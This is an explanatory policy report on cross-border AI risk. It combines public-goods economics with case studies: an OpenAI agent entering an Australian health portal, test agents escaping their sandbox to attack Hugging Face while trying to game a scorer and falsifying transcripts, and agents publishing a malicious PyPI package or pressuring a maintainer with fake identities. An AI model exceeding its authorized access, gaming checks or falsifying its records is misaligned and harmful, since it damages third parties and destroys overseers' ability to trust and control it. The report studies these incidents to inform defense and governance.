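# AI risks that no country or company can defend against alone

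## What a party can protect by itself and what it cannot

One party's decisions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can harm another party. A party here is any state or company that decides for itself how to build, use or defend against AI. For example, a company might release a system without proper testing and harm another company's customers, or a government might rush a military system into service and endanger neighboring countries. Researchers in AI governance, who study the laws, institutions and agreements around AI, disagree about how far a careful party can protect itself against such risks and where it needs the agreement of others, including competitors.

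Governments have tended to stress international agreement. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, declared that many risks from AI are "inherently international in nature". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument that states have a duty to regulate AI, repeats the line but concedes that the forces driving AI development make international cooperation extremely hard. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) goes further and says that no single country can address global challenges alone. That is not true of every global challenge, since one country with a good enough rocket program could deal with an asteroid on course for Earth. Whether one country could deal with a given danger from AI alone depends on how the harm comes about.

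Suppose a state has done everything right at home. It keeps its government networks in good repair, tests AI systems before its agencies use them, and trains people to respond when something breaks. These are unilateral defenses, meaning protective measures that one party can take without any other party's consent. A rival, meaning a competitor that the state's laws and orders do not reach, puts an AI system in charge of a large logistics business after a few weeks of testing. The system malfunctions and damages software that thousands of firms around the world build into their own products. Two days later, the state's banks cannot clear payments because a supplier of one of their suppliers ran the damaged code, even though nobody attacked the state and its own AI systems worked properly.

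In 1988 a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Scotland. Brookings' *Interdependent Security* concludes that even an airline that screens its own bags perfectly remains at risk from bags transferred from other airlines. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly argues that strong security at one AI company gives limited protection if its competitors deploy vulnerable systems that bad actors can exploit.

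### The decision, the path and the landing

Someone could have stopped the harm to the banks at three points: the rival's decision to deploy after so little testing, which created the danger; the software that so many firms shared, through which it spread; and the banks' own systems, where backups or a second supplier would have kept payments moving.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide protection in a similar way. They describe three layers of defense: prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing to global scale, and resilience stops it from reaching everyone. Because their subject is extinction, resilience means only that some people survive, a much weaker requirement than keeping a payment system working. Two of their points still apply here. They think it is usually best to invest heavily in all the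 layers. They also hold that prevention often works best at the source, since whoever creates a risk tends to have the most leverage over it, although almost anyone could in principle do something to make it less likely.

Unilateral defense mostly limits harm once it arrives. A state can order its own banks to keep backups without any foreign agreement. It can also do something to stop harm from spreading, for instance by paying people to repair widely used software. To influence other parties' decisions that lead to harm, it has little beyond persuasion, payment and threats, and threats carry dangers of their own.

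The people harmed are also usually not the people who made the decision. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk and could revise their ratings after seeing the others'. The panel judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, the most responsibility for addressing the risks. The survey did not ask about rivals specifically. But if this gap between the vulnerable and the responsible exists within a single country, where voters and courts can put pressure on those responsible, it should be wider across a border.

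None of this shows that a failure abroad will spread to other countries. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that every step from an initial failure to a wide catastrophe needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step does not support the others. On their account, dependence on the same models, infrastructure or decision procedures makes spread across borders plausible, because failures may then hit many institutions at once. Where two countries share little, one country's own good defenses may be nearly enough to protect it from a failure in the other.

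### How economists classify shared protection

Safety from such harms is what economists call a public good. One person can benefit from it without leaving less for others, and nobody can keep others from benefiting, so each beneficiary is tempted to free ride by letting someone else pay. A national government deals with this problem by taxing and spending, but there is no world government to do the same among countries.

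The textbook theory assumes that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everybody contributes. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described other possibilities. With a best-shot good, how much everyone gets depends on the largest single effort, so one able party can solve the problem for all. With a weakest-link good, it depends on the smallest effort, so safety is limited by the least careful participant. The economist Scott Barrett extended the list for goods that countries supply to one another in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*. His additions included mutual restraint, where the good exists only if every country refrains from doing something. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reprinted his table and tried applying it to AI.

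Asteroid deflection is the standard best-shot case. Barrett explains in a commentary for Resources, *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, that the stakes are so high that a single country would find it worthwhile to pay for the whole defense, and international cooperation "would not even be needed". That is true only because extinction would be such a large loss. Best-shot goods in general still tend to run short without coordination, a reviewer of *Why Cooperate?* notes, because leaders would rather see some other capable country pay. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory on people in a laboratory. Their results strongly confirmed its prediction that free riding is greatest with best-shot goods and least with weakest-link goods.

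Barrett's example of a weakest-link problem is smallpox. When the eradication campaign began, the disease killed over a million people a year, and the campaign could succeed only if every country stamped it out. The last endemic case appeared in Somalia in 1977. Barrett writes that smallpox would still be with us if health workers had failed to isolate that patient and vaccinate the people around him. Somalia then had a government that could help, but it fell in 1991, and he doubts that the world could repeat the achievement now. This qualifies the laboratory result that nobody gains by shirking in a weakest-link game, since shirkers also reduce their own protection. That incentive doesn't help when a participant lacks the means to do its part.

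A ban on nuclear tests is a case of mutual restraint. A state can end its own testing, but that doesn't stop others from testing. As in weakest-link problems such as smallpox eradication, one defector spoils the result. But a country that lets smallpox persist gains nothing, whereas a country that tests while the rest abstain may get a better weapon. Barrett's table therefore lists enforcement as a difficulty for mutual restraint, though cost sharing is unnecessary because abstaining needs no budget. Treaties and norms are two remedies. As an example of a norm, AI Impacts cites the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945 through several wars in which a nuclear power could have gained by breaking it.

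### Where the four dangers fall

Four dangers recur in the debate about AI and rivals: reckless deployment by a rival, misaligned systems from abroad, attacks on shared infrastructure, and race pressure. Each fits most naturally into one class, but each classification can be disputed.

Reckless deployment looks like a weakest-link problem. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) classes it that way because unsafe development in any one place could endanger everyone, much as a disease that arises in one country can spread to others. The paper therefore suggests basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI. The classification holds if a rival is careless because it lacks skill or money, since it would then benefit from help and have good reason to accept it. If the rival is careless because moving fast gives it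 an advantage, the problem is like the one a test ban addresses, and offers of training will do little. An outside observer may find it hard to tell which reason applies.

A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. This can happen without hostility, if the system learns an objective that differs from what its designers meant. Research on preventing misalignment and the use of that research fall into different classes. AI Impacts treats the technical problem of making advanced AI safe as a single best effort, like the asteroid, and Blomquist and colleagues say much the same of breakthroughs such as formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified. One laboratory could find a method that benefits everyone. But the method protects a careful state only when its rival also applies it, so its use is again a weakest-link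 problem. The laboratory may also prefer to keep the method to itself. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety research is often hard to separate from research that makes systems more powerful, so a government may believe that sharing safety methods would strengthen its rivals. The whole danger would be a best-shot problem if a single government could find and stop a misaligned system wherever it ran, but nobody has shown that any government can.

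Shared infrastructure means systems that many countries depend on and none controls, such as open-source software, internet routing and undersea cables. The airline case suggests that such systems are only as secure as their least careful user, since an attacker can enter there. But one competent team can fix a flaw in common software for everybody, and a defender who has a new capability before attackers do can use the head start to make such fixes. Every user still has to install the fix, though, and the slow ones stay open to attack. Of the four dangers, this is the one where a rich and capable party can do the most for others without a rival's permission.

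Race pressure, the incentive to cut safety work because a competitor may get there first, is the clearest case of a risk that requires mutual restraint, and AI Impacts classifies it that way. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel about a similar risk, in which developers or states rush AI out for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, within five years if current practice continued. Saeri and colleagues warn that such figures summarize beliefs and are not measured frequencies, but the figures do support the ranking, in which competition tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest severity score.

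Blomquist and colleagues sort AI safety into total effort, weakest link and best shot, with no class for mutual restraint. They treat racing separately, as a prisoner's dilemma in which each state holds back on safety for fear that its competitor will spend on offense. The omission matters because money and technical help, which serve the other classes well, do not remove the temptation to defect. Blomquist and colleagues also recognize that a great power acting alone in its own interests may provide some safety for everyone, but that its uncoordinated actions may also intensify the race.

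In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also challenge the division between risks a party can reduce alone and risks it cannot. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and they urge the United States to pursue both unilateral and cooperative safety efforts and to avoid provoking a race. If they are right about China, the United States is creating part of the race pressure itself and could reduce that part without a treaty. Their argument depends on China's intentions, which outsiders cannot easily check and Beijing could change.

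A government can handle some risks alone that a company cannot. A company cannot slow its competitors, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that it cannot credibly commit to its own standards without outside enforcement. A government can pass a law that binds every company in the country, so it can handle race pressure among domestic firms by itself if it is willing to accept that they may fall behind foreign firms.

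### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much these distinctions matter. They are illustrative only and estimate nothing. Suppose a rival's AI has a 10% chance each year of a serious accident, which would cost our state 100 units. Of these, 60 come from direct effects on the state's own systems and 40 arrive through shared ones. Write p for the yearly chance, D for the direct harm, S for the shared harm and d for the fraction of direct harm that home defenses stop. The expected yearly loss is

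L = p × [(1 − d) × D + S]

If a rival has a 10% chance of an accident that would do a state 60 units of direct harm and 40 of indirect harm, the state's expected loss with no defenses is 0.10 × 100, or 10 units. Home defenses that stop 80% of the direct harm reduce it to 0.10 × (12 + 40), or 5.2 units. Defenses that stop all the direct harm still leave an expected loss of 4 units. If the rival also agrees to measures that halve its accident rate, the state with 80% defenses expects to lose 2.6 units.

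| Home defenses | Rival's accident chance 10% a year | Rival's accident chance 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Stop 80% of direct harm | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Stop all direct harm | 4.0 | 2.0 |

A government can achieve the largest single reduction in the left-hand column, from 10 to 5.2, without anyone else's consent, and it would be foolish to wait for a treaty first. After that, the returns shrink quickly. Going from good home defenses to perfect ones, which no country has, saves 1.2 units, while halving the rival's accident rate saves 2.6.

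These results depend on how the harm divides between what home defenses can stop (D) and what comes through shared systems (S). With perfect home defenses, the expected loss would be 1 if 10 of the 100 units of harm came through shared systems, and 9 if 90 did. The case for an agreement would be much weaker in the first case. One party can also reduce S somewhat by itself. If the state paid for repairs to common software that cut the shared harm from 40 to 30, its expected loss with 80% home defenses would fall from 5.2 to 4.2, even if the rival agreed to nothing.

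The formula also holds p fixed, but p would rise if a rival saw the state's preparations as a bid for advantage and hurried its own projects. Even so, with 80% home defenses, p would have to reach about 19% before the state was as badly off as with no defenses. Fear of provoking a rival is therefore a poor reason for a state to leave its own banks without backups.

Home defenses reduce the damage from an accident but not its frequency, a difference the yearly average does not show. If the chance of an accident is 10% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 65%; at 5% a year, it is about 40%. The yearly average is a fair guide to losses that a country can absorb and repair. But if the losses that come through shared systems were beyond repair, those ten-year chances would matter far more than anything in the table.

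## An American company's AI agent in an Australian government portal

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks without a person directing each step, opened non-public files on an Australian government website. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was running the agent in an internal test and had asked it to research public spending on medicine. The website belonged to Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the country's universal health insurance, and held statistics on the scheme. The direct harm was small. But Australia had no say in the test, so the case shows fairly clearly what a country can do about a danger that starts abroad and what it has to leave to others.

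### From June to December

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases its timeline on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament, and puts the breach between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had already failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The non-public material the agent accessed consisted of aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

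OpenAI discovered the breach around 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, while reviewing billions of test and training runs. It was reviewing them because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an American AI company, in July. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the message the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September.

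| Interval | Days | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's discovery | 54 | OpenAI, by watching its tests; Australia, by noticing the intrusion |
| OpenAI's discovery to its email | 30 | OpenAI |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 9 | Australia |

OpenAI told Australia that it had spent the 30 days "validating and investigating the facts". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained further at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported his testimony that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. Kwon apologized and said that OpenAI would now notify those affected at once, even with partial information. He said it also monitored models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended use of the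 internet. As some evidence that this worked, he said that OpenAI had told the state government of New South Wales about another breach the week before, within 48 hours.

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies, though he did not publish the review. He promised mandatory standards for AI companies and an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), companies would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents and let Australia's AI Safety Institute assess their models. Ministers also want to consider making it a criminal offense for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model it developed.

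A parliamentary committee then made 46 recommendations of its own, which *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, summarized on 2 December. None of this was law by that date, and the government plans to introduce its bill in 2027.

### What Australia could do alone

Australia was responsible for securing the portal. By May 2026, an advisory under the government's Protective Security Policy Framework had already told agencies that consistent attention to security basics remained their most effective defense against the risks from frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. It also said agencies did not need these models themselves to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

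The advice seems sound for this case. Kwon called the breach "not super sophisticated", and Services Australia began repairing and hardening the portal within days of reading the email. In 2024 the Australian National Audit Office had already found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective" and made ten recommendations, all of which the agency accepted. The audit dealt with incident handling and recovery, so it doesn't prove that the portal itself was poorly maintained.

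Detection mattered at least as much, because OpenAI's slowness in August and September would have done little harm if Services Australia had noticed the intrusion in June. Instead, Australia learned of the breach from the company responsible for it, and Albanese asked investigators to find out why government systems had missed it. Richard Marles, the defense minister, said the rapid review "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections". That may be true of the government as a whole, but it is hard to reconcile with 84 days in which nobody noticed the intrusion, and outsiders cannot check it because the report is unpublished.

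Australia could also investigate and legislate without anyone's permission. Its investigators could examine the portal themselves, but OpenAI held the records of what it had asked the agent to do and how the agent went about it. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence. If it had refused, Australia would have needed help from American authorities.

OpenAI made all the decisions that created the danger. It tested a model without the usual safeguards, let the model reach live websites, and reviewed the runs only after another incident. It alone decided when to tell Australia. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

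OpenAI has since changed several of these practices without a treaty or a new Australian law, which suggests that a country in Australia's position is not helpless. Public anger, a call from the prime minister to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a televised apology led the company to act within weeks. But OpenAI wants to invest and sell in Australia, and it could reverse voluntary changes when the attention fades.

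### Access to the market

A government can set conditions on companies that do business in its country, even if it cannot give orders to a laboratory in California. Albanese's standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to the Associated Press report *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Because the standards would apply to companies, they could in principle cover models that a company never sells in Australia. This matters because the agent in the Medicare portal ran on an unreleased model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

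This tool reaches further into a foreign developer's conduct than any other a country can use alone, but its strength depends on what the developer would lose by leaving. A company has reason to stay in a country while its expected profit there exceeds the cost of compliance plus expected fines. Olivia Shen, a national security and AI expert, pointed out in The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) that AI companies could leave a small market like Australia more easily than a large one. Their leaving would also hurt Australia, because the government is counting on AI to raise the country's productivity.

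Shen suggested that the fines in an online safety bill, up to A$109.2 million, might serve as a benchmark for AI companies. Two weeks later, Parliament passed the bill as the Digital Duty of Care Act, with a maximum fine of 5% of global revenue instead, according to WPXI's *Australia passes online safety law*. For a hypothetical company with revenue of US$30 billion, that would be US$1.5 billion, about twenty times the original maximum. The Act deals with harm to users of online services, including chatbots, and seems poorly suited to an agent that breaks into a government server. But it shows that Australia will threaten large penalties, even though the American ambassador objected that the law would burden American companies disproportionately.

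Past some point, however, a bigger fine gives a company a reason to leave the Australian market, because it does not make that market more valuable. A company that left could still run agents on the open internet, where Australian websites would be as exposed as before. Several countries could reduce this problem by setting the same conditions together, since leaving all their markets would cost a company far more. They would have to agree among themselves, but would not need the consent of the developer's own government.

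The European Union has the size that Australia lacks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that govern general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include the models behind chatbots. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules also apply to developers outside Europe that place a model on the European market.

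That condition leaves a gap, and the Medicare case fits it almost exactly. If OpenAI's agent had entered a health portal in Portugal instead, the Act might not have applied. The Act largely excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. It also exempts a developer's own model used only for internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission could dispute that last condition, but its case would be uncertain with an unreleased model. If the developer later sold the same model in Europe, its duties would also cover risks from the model's development. A developer that kept its most capable model for its own use, or sold it only outside Europe, might never come under those duties.

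Even where the Act applies, it requires developers to report only serious incidents, such as deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The theft of some aggregate statistics might not qualify. Developers report to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities within the EU, but they are not obliged to tell the Australian government.

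The Australian committee tried to address the internal stage by calling for evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities. It suggests that companies training their models offshore could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. If adopted, this would cover the decisions that the European rules tend to miss, but it would also make an Australian law depend on foreign institutes and on whatever access their governments or the companies allow them.

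### Who could be sued, and where

An agent is not a legal person, so a claim over the portal would have to be brought against OpenAI or people who work there. The obvious claimant is the Australian government, whose loss was mostly the cost of investigating and repairing its systems. Patients have little to sue over if the agent never reached their records.

An Australian court could probably hear the government's claim, since the damage occurred in Australia. If OpenAI kept enough assets there, the government could easily collect the money. Otherwise it would have to ask a US court to enforce the judgment. California's statute on foreign money judgments lets courts enforce awards of damages but excludes fines and other penalties. A penalty from the planned regulator would therefore have force mainly because OpenAI could lose access to the Australian market.

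The government could also sue in an American court. US federal law lets the victim of a computer intrusion sue for damages within two years of the intrusion or of discovering the damage, typically if its losses reach $5,000. But the claimant must show intentional access without authorization. OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend", and it is unclear how a court would apply the intent requirement to a company whose software determined the route.

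Criminal law runs into the same difficulty. Australia prohibits computer intrusion, and Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. This was still unclear in November, according to the Associated Press. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reported that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The victim was a government agency, so the government could presumably have reported it. The proposed "failure to prevent" offense would avoid the question of intent by making liability depend on whether the company took reasonable steps. Home affairs minister Tony Burke defended the idea, saying nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

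A prosecutor would still need evidence of what those steps were, and most of it would be in the developer's files. OpenAI found the breach by searching its own records, and a company that expects to be punished for what it finds has less reason to search. The committee would therefore bar regulators from using a company's compulsory reports to penalize it, while letting them investigate independently. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) noted that the rapid review likewise recommended exploring protection for timely disclosures, including those of near misses. The protection should bring in more reports, but in this case Australia would have had nothing to investigate independently until OpenAI's email arrived.

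Lawsuits are also slow. Nobody told the first potential claimant over the Medicare portal for 84 days, and new legislation would not normally apply to conduct in June 2026. By Burke's estimate, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation has fallen from two and a half years to about ten hours. Liability can still improve a developer's behavior before an accident if the developer expects to pay afterward. That works best for losses the company could afford. Damages from an accident on the scale of a national payment failure might exceed everything the developer owns.

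An agreement between Australia and the United States would have helped most at these points. It could have required American developers to notify a foreign victim within days and preserve the records of the run, and committed American authorities to help investigators obtain those records. Australia's planned law would impose the same duties on the companies directly, which may be enough for those that value the Australian market.

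### If the developer sat in a rival state

OpenAI sells its products in Australia, answers to an allied government and sent a senior executive to apologize. But a military laboratory in a hostile state could plausibly run a similar test and have its agent stray into the same portal by accident. The Australian Signals Directorate's annual threat report, which The Straits Times covered in October in *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*, named the unintended actions of AI agents as a new threat. It also described how hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea had recently targeted Australia or its allies.

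Most of the tools above would then fail. The laboratory has no Australian customers to lose. A foreign state is generally immune from lawsuits over its governmental acts, and it would not extradite its own researchers. Australia could impose sanctions or ban the country's commercial AI products, but only after it had found the intrusion and traced it to its source.

Australia would also struggle to tell whether the intrusion was deliberate. An accidental intrusion from a hostile state's network looks much like espionage, and investigators could not see the laboratory's instructions to the agent. The government might retaliate for an accident or excuse an attack. The rival could say that the test had gone wrong, but it could hardly prove this without opening military records. An incident channel, a standing line for governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents, would help only if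 the rival were willing to use it and Australia had some reason to believe what the rival said.

Repairing the portal would protect it as well against this intruder as against OpenAI's agent. But no one would email Australia a warning, so it would have to rely on its own monitoring, which in 2026 missed the intrusion for 84 days.

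## The Hugging Face break-in and attacks on systems everyone uses

The break-in that led OpenAI to the Medicare intrusion happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers publish AI models, data and code for others to download. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users, more than 2 million public models and over 500,000 public datasets for 2025. By August 2026 it had 2.96 million models and a million datasets, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives*.

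Much of Hugging Face's importance comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run the models and no one can recall them. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a paper under review, describes the site as the primary global platform for sharing them. Developers in competing countries use it, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) compares the popularity of American and Chinese open models largely by their Hugging Face downloads.

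Hugging Face only loosely fits the definition of shared infrastructure, because one company runs it and that company is subject to American law. This makes little difference to users in other countries. A hospital in Warsaw that builds on a model downloaded from Hugging Face has no say in how the company protects its servers, and the Polish government has very little, but damage to the model would still affect the hospital.

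### The break-in

On 7 July OpenAI resumed tests of how well its models can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, two models were involved in the break-in: GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company also sells to the public, and a research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI ran both without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products, to measure their full abilities. It intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

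By 8 July some agents had reached the internet anyway and found a way to leave messages for each other. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. The agents started with login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. They ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In under 13 hours they went from initial access to one machine to administrator-level access to several groups of machines. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13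 July, including the preparations.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answers. They kept going because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task, but took part anyway.

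METR's account is the best independent one, but it has limits. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information. They had over a thousand very long transcripts and relied on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the material. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The falsifications were small, but they suggest that a developer's logs may not be reliable evidence in future disputes.

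OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack before it began:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents in training exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to a cyber test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken over an internal program that supplies their software; it makes repairs and resumes testing two days later |
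| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, not knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI reveals suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

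Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes early warnings of the break-in. Only OpenAI received these warnings, so Hugging Face could not have acted on them, however good its security was.

### What Hugging Face did by itself

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from daily noise, detected the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that by 16 July the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets.

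The outcome could have been worse. On 13 July, agents changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a change to the code, which never took effect. An attacker that wanted to harm Hugging Face's users, rather than just pass a test, would have had a reason to continue.

Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. The model's developer is the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). An American company thus used a Chinese model to defend itself against an American AI system, and it needed no one's permission in either country.

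Attackers can download the same model on the same terms. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to match the capabilities of its own agents soon. If it is right, the next agents to break into Hugging Face may belong to someone who won't investigate the break-in or tell Hugging Face about it. In July, Hugging Face could repair its systems without help, but it learned from OpenAI who was responsible. Its own records contained the name of an OpenAI server, so it might eventually have worked this out itself, but a more careful attacker would not have left that name behind.

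### Attacks through open-source software

Attackers can use open-source software to reach people they don't know, because anyone may copy it and build it into other products. After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into a total of three real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the access to a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the test environment. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did. They also ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products, though they had received their usual safety training.

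In one of the three incidents, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 systems downloaded and ran it, including a security company's scanner that checks such packages for malware. The model used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company, which it had not set out to attack. PyPI's own security systems then removed the package, which protected all later users but not the 15 systems that had already run it.

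Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failure than to misalignment, since the models had reason to think the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. That is partly fair, but one older model kept going after it realized it was attacking a real company. A newer one stopped when it realized this, which is encouraging, although three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

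The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber test with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

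In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press one of the people who maintain the project to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI ended the runs within an hour of the first alert, and GitHub, which hosts the project, helped to clean up. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being watchful.

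These numbers are a poor guide to how often such behavior would occur elsewhere. By subtraction, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 contained unsanctioned actions, or about one in five. But the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Some of the instructions also contained errors that made the task look unsolvable by legitimate means. AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet, as OpenAI pointed out in its account of the episode.

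GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI began to release in September, tried something similar in simulation. OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the model, describes independent evaluations in which Astra created fake identities and attempted attacks on simulated open-source maintainers, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

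OpenAI's launch announcement left out these findings, as Socket points out. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and that Astra never had, which gave a very different impression. Both sets of results may be correct, because how often an agent strays depends on its task and rules. But a foreign government that had read only the announcement would not have known about the simulated attacks on maintainers.

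### One repair and many installations

OpenAI's agents got out through flaws in a commercial program from JFrog that many businesses could be running. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog, which released a corrected version. Willison (2026), a software developer, noted that the release credits OpenAI with reporting eight flaws. This part of the problem is best-shot, meaning that one company's discovery can protect everyone who installs the fix.

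The weakest-link part is installation. Suppose that a bank depends on n suppliers and that each installs a repair in time with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is

P = qⁿ

If each supplier has a 99% chance of being on time, a bank with 50 suppliers has about a 60% chance that none is late. With 500 suppliers, the chance is below 1%. Real suppliers differ, and one late supplier would not necessarily bring down the bank. The bank can also reduce its risk, without anyone else's consent, by making its payments depend on fewer suppliers. Still, when a system has enough users, some will probably leave gaps even if all of them are very diligent.

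AI agents make those gaps easier to find. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an agent that could not reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 others until it found a company with weak defenses. A human attacker might never have bothered with that company.

Repairs can also come too slowly at the source. OpenAI reported one flaw to JFrog on 6 July and blocked it on its own network, but within three days its agents had got out through a different one. Each repair protects everyone against only one flaw, and no one knows how many remain in widely used software.

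### Cables and internet routing

Undersea cables carry nearly all data traffic between continents. They have 150 to 200 faults a year, according to an industry estimate cited by the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technology. Most are accidents caused by fishing and ships' anchors. Only specialized ships can repair the cables, and the world has a few dozen.

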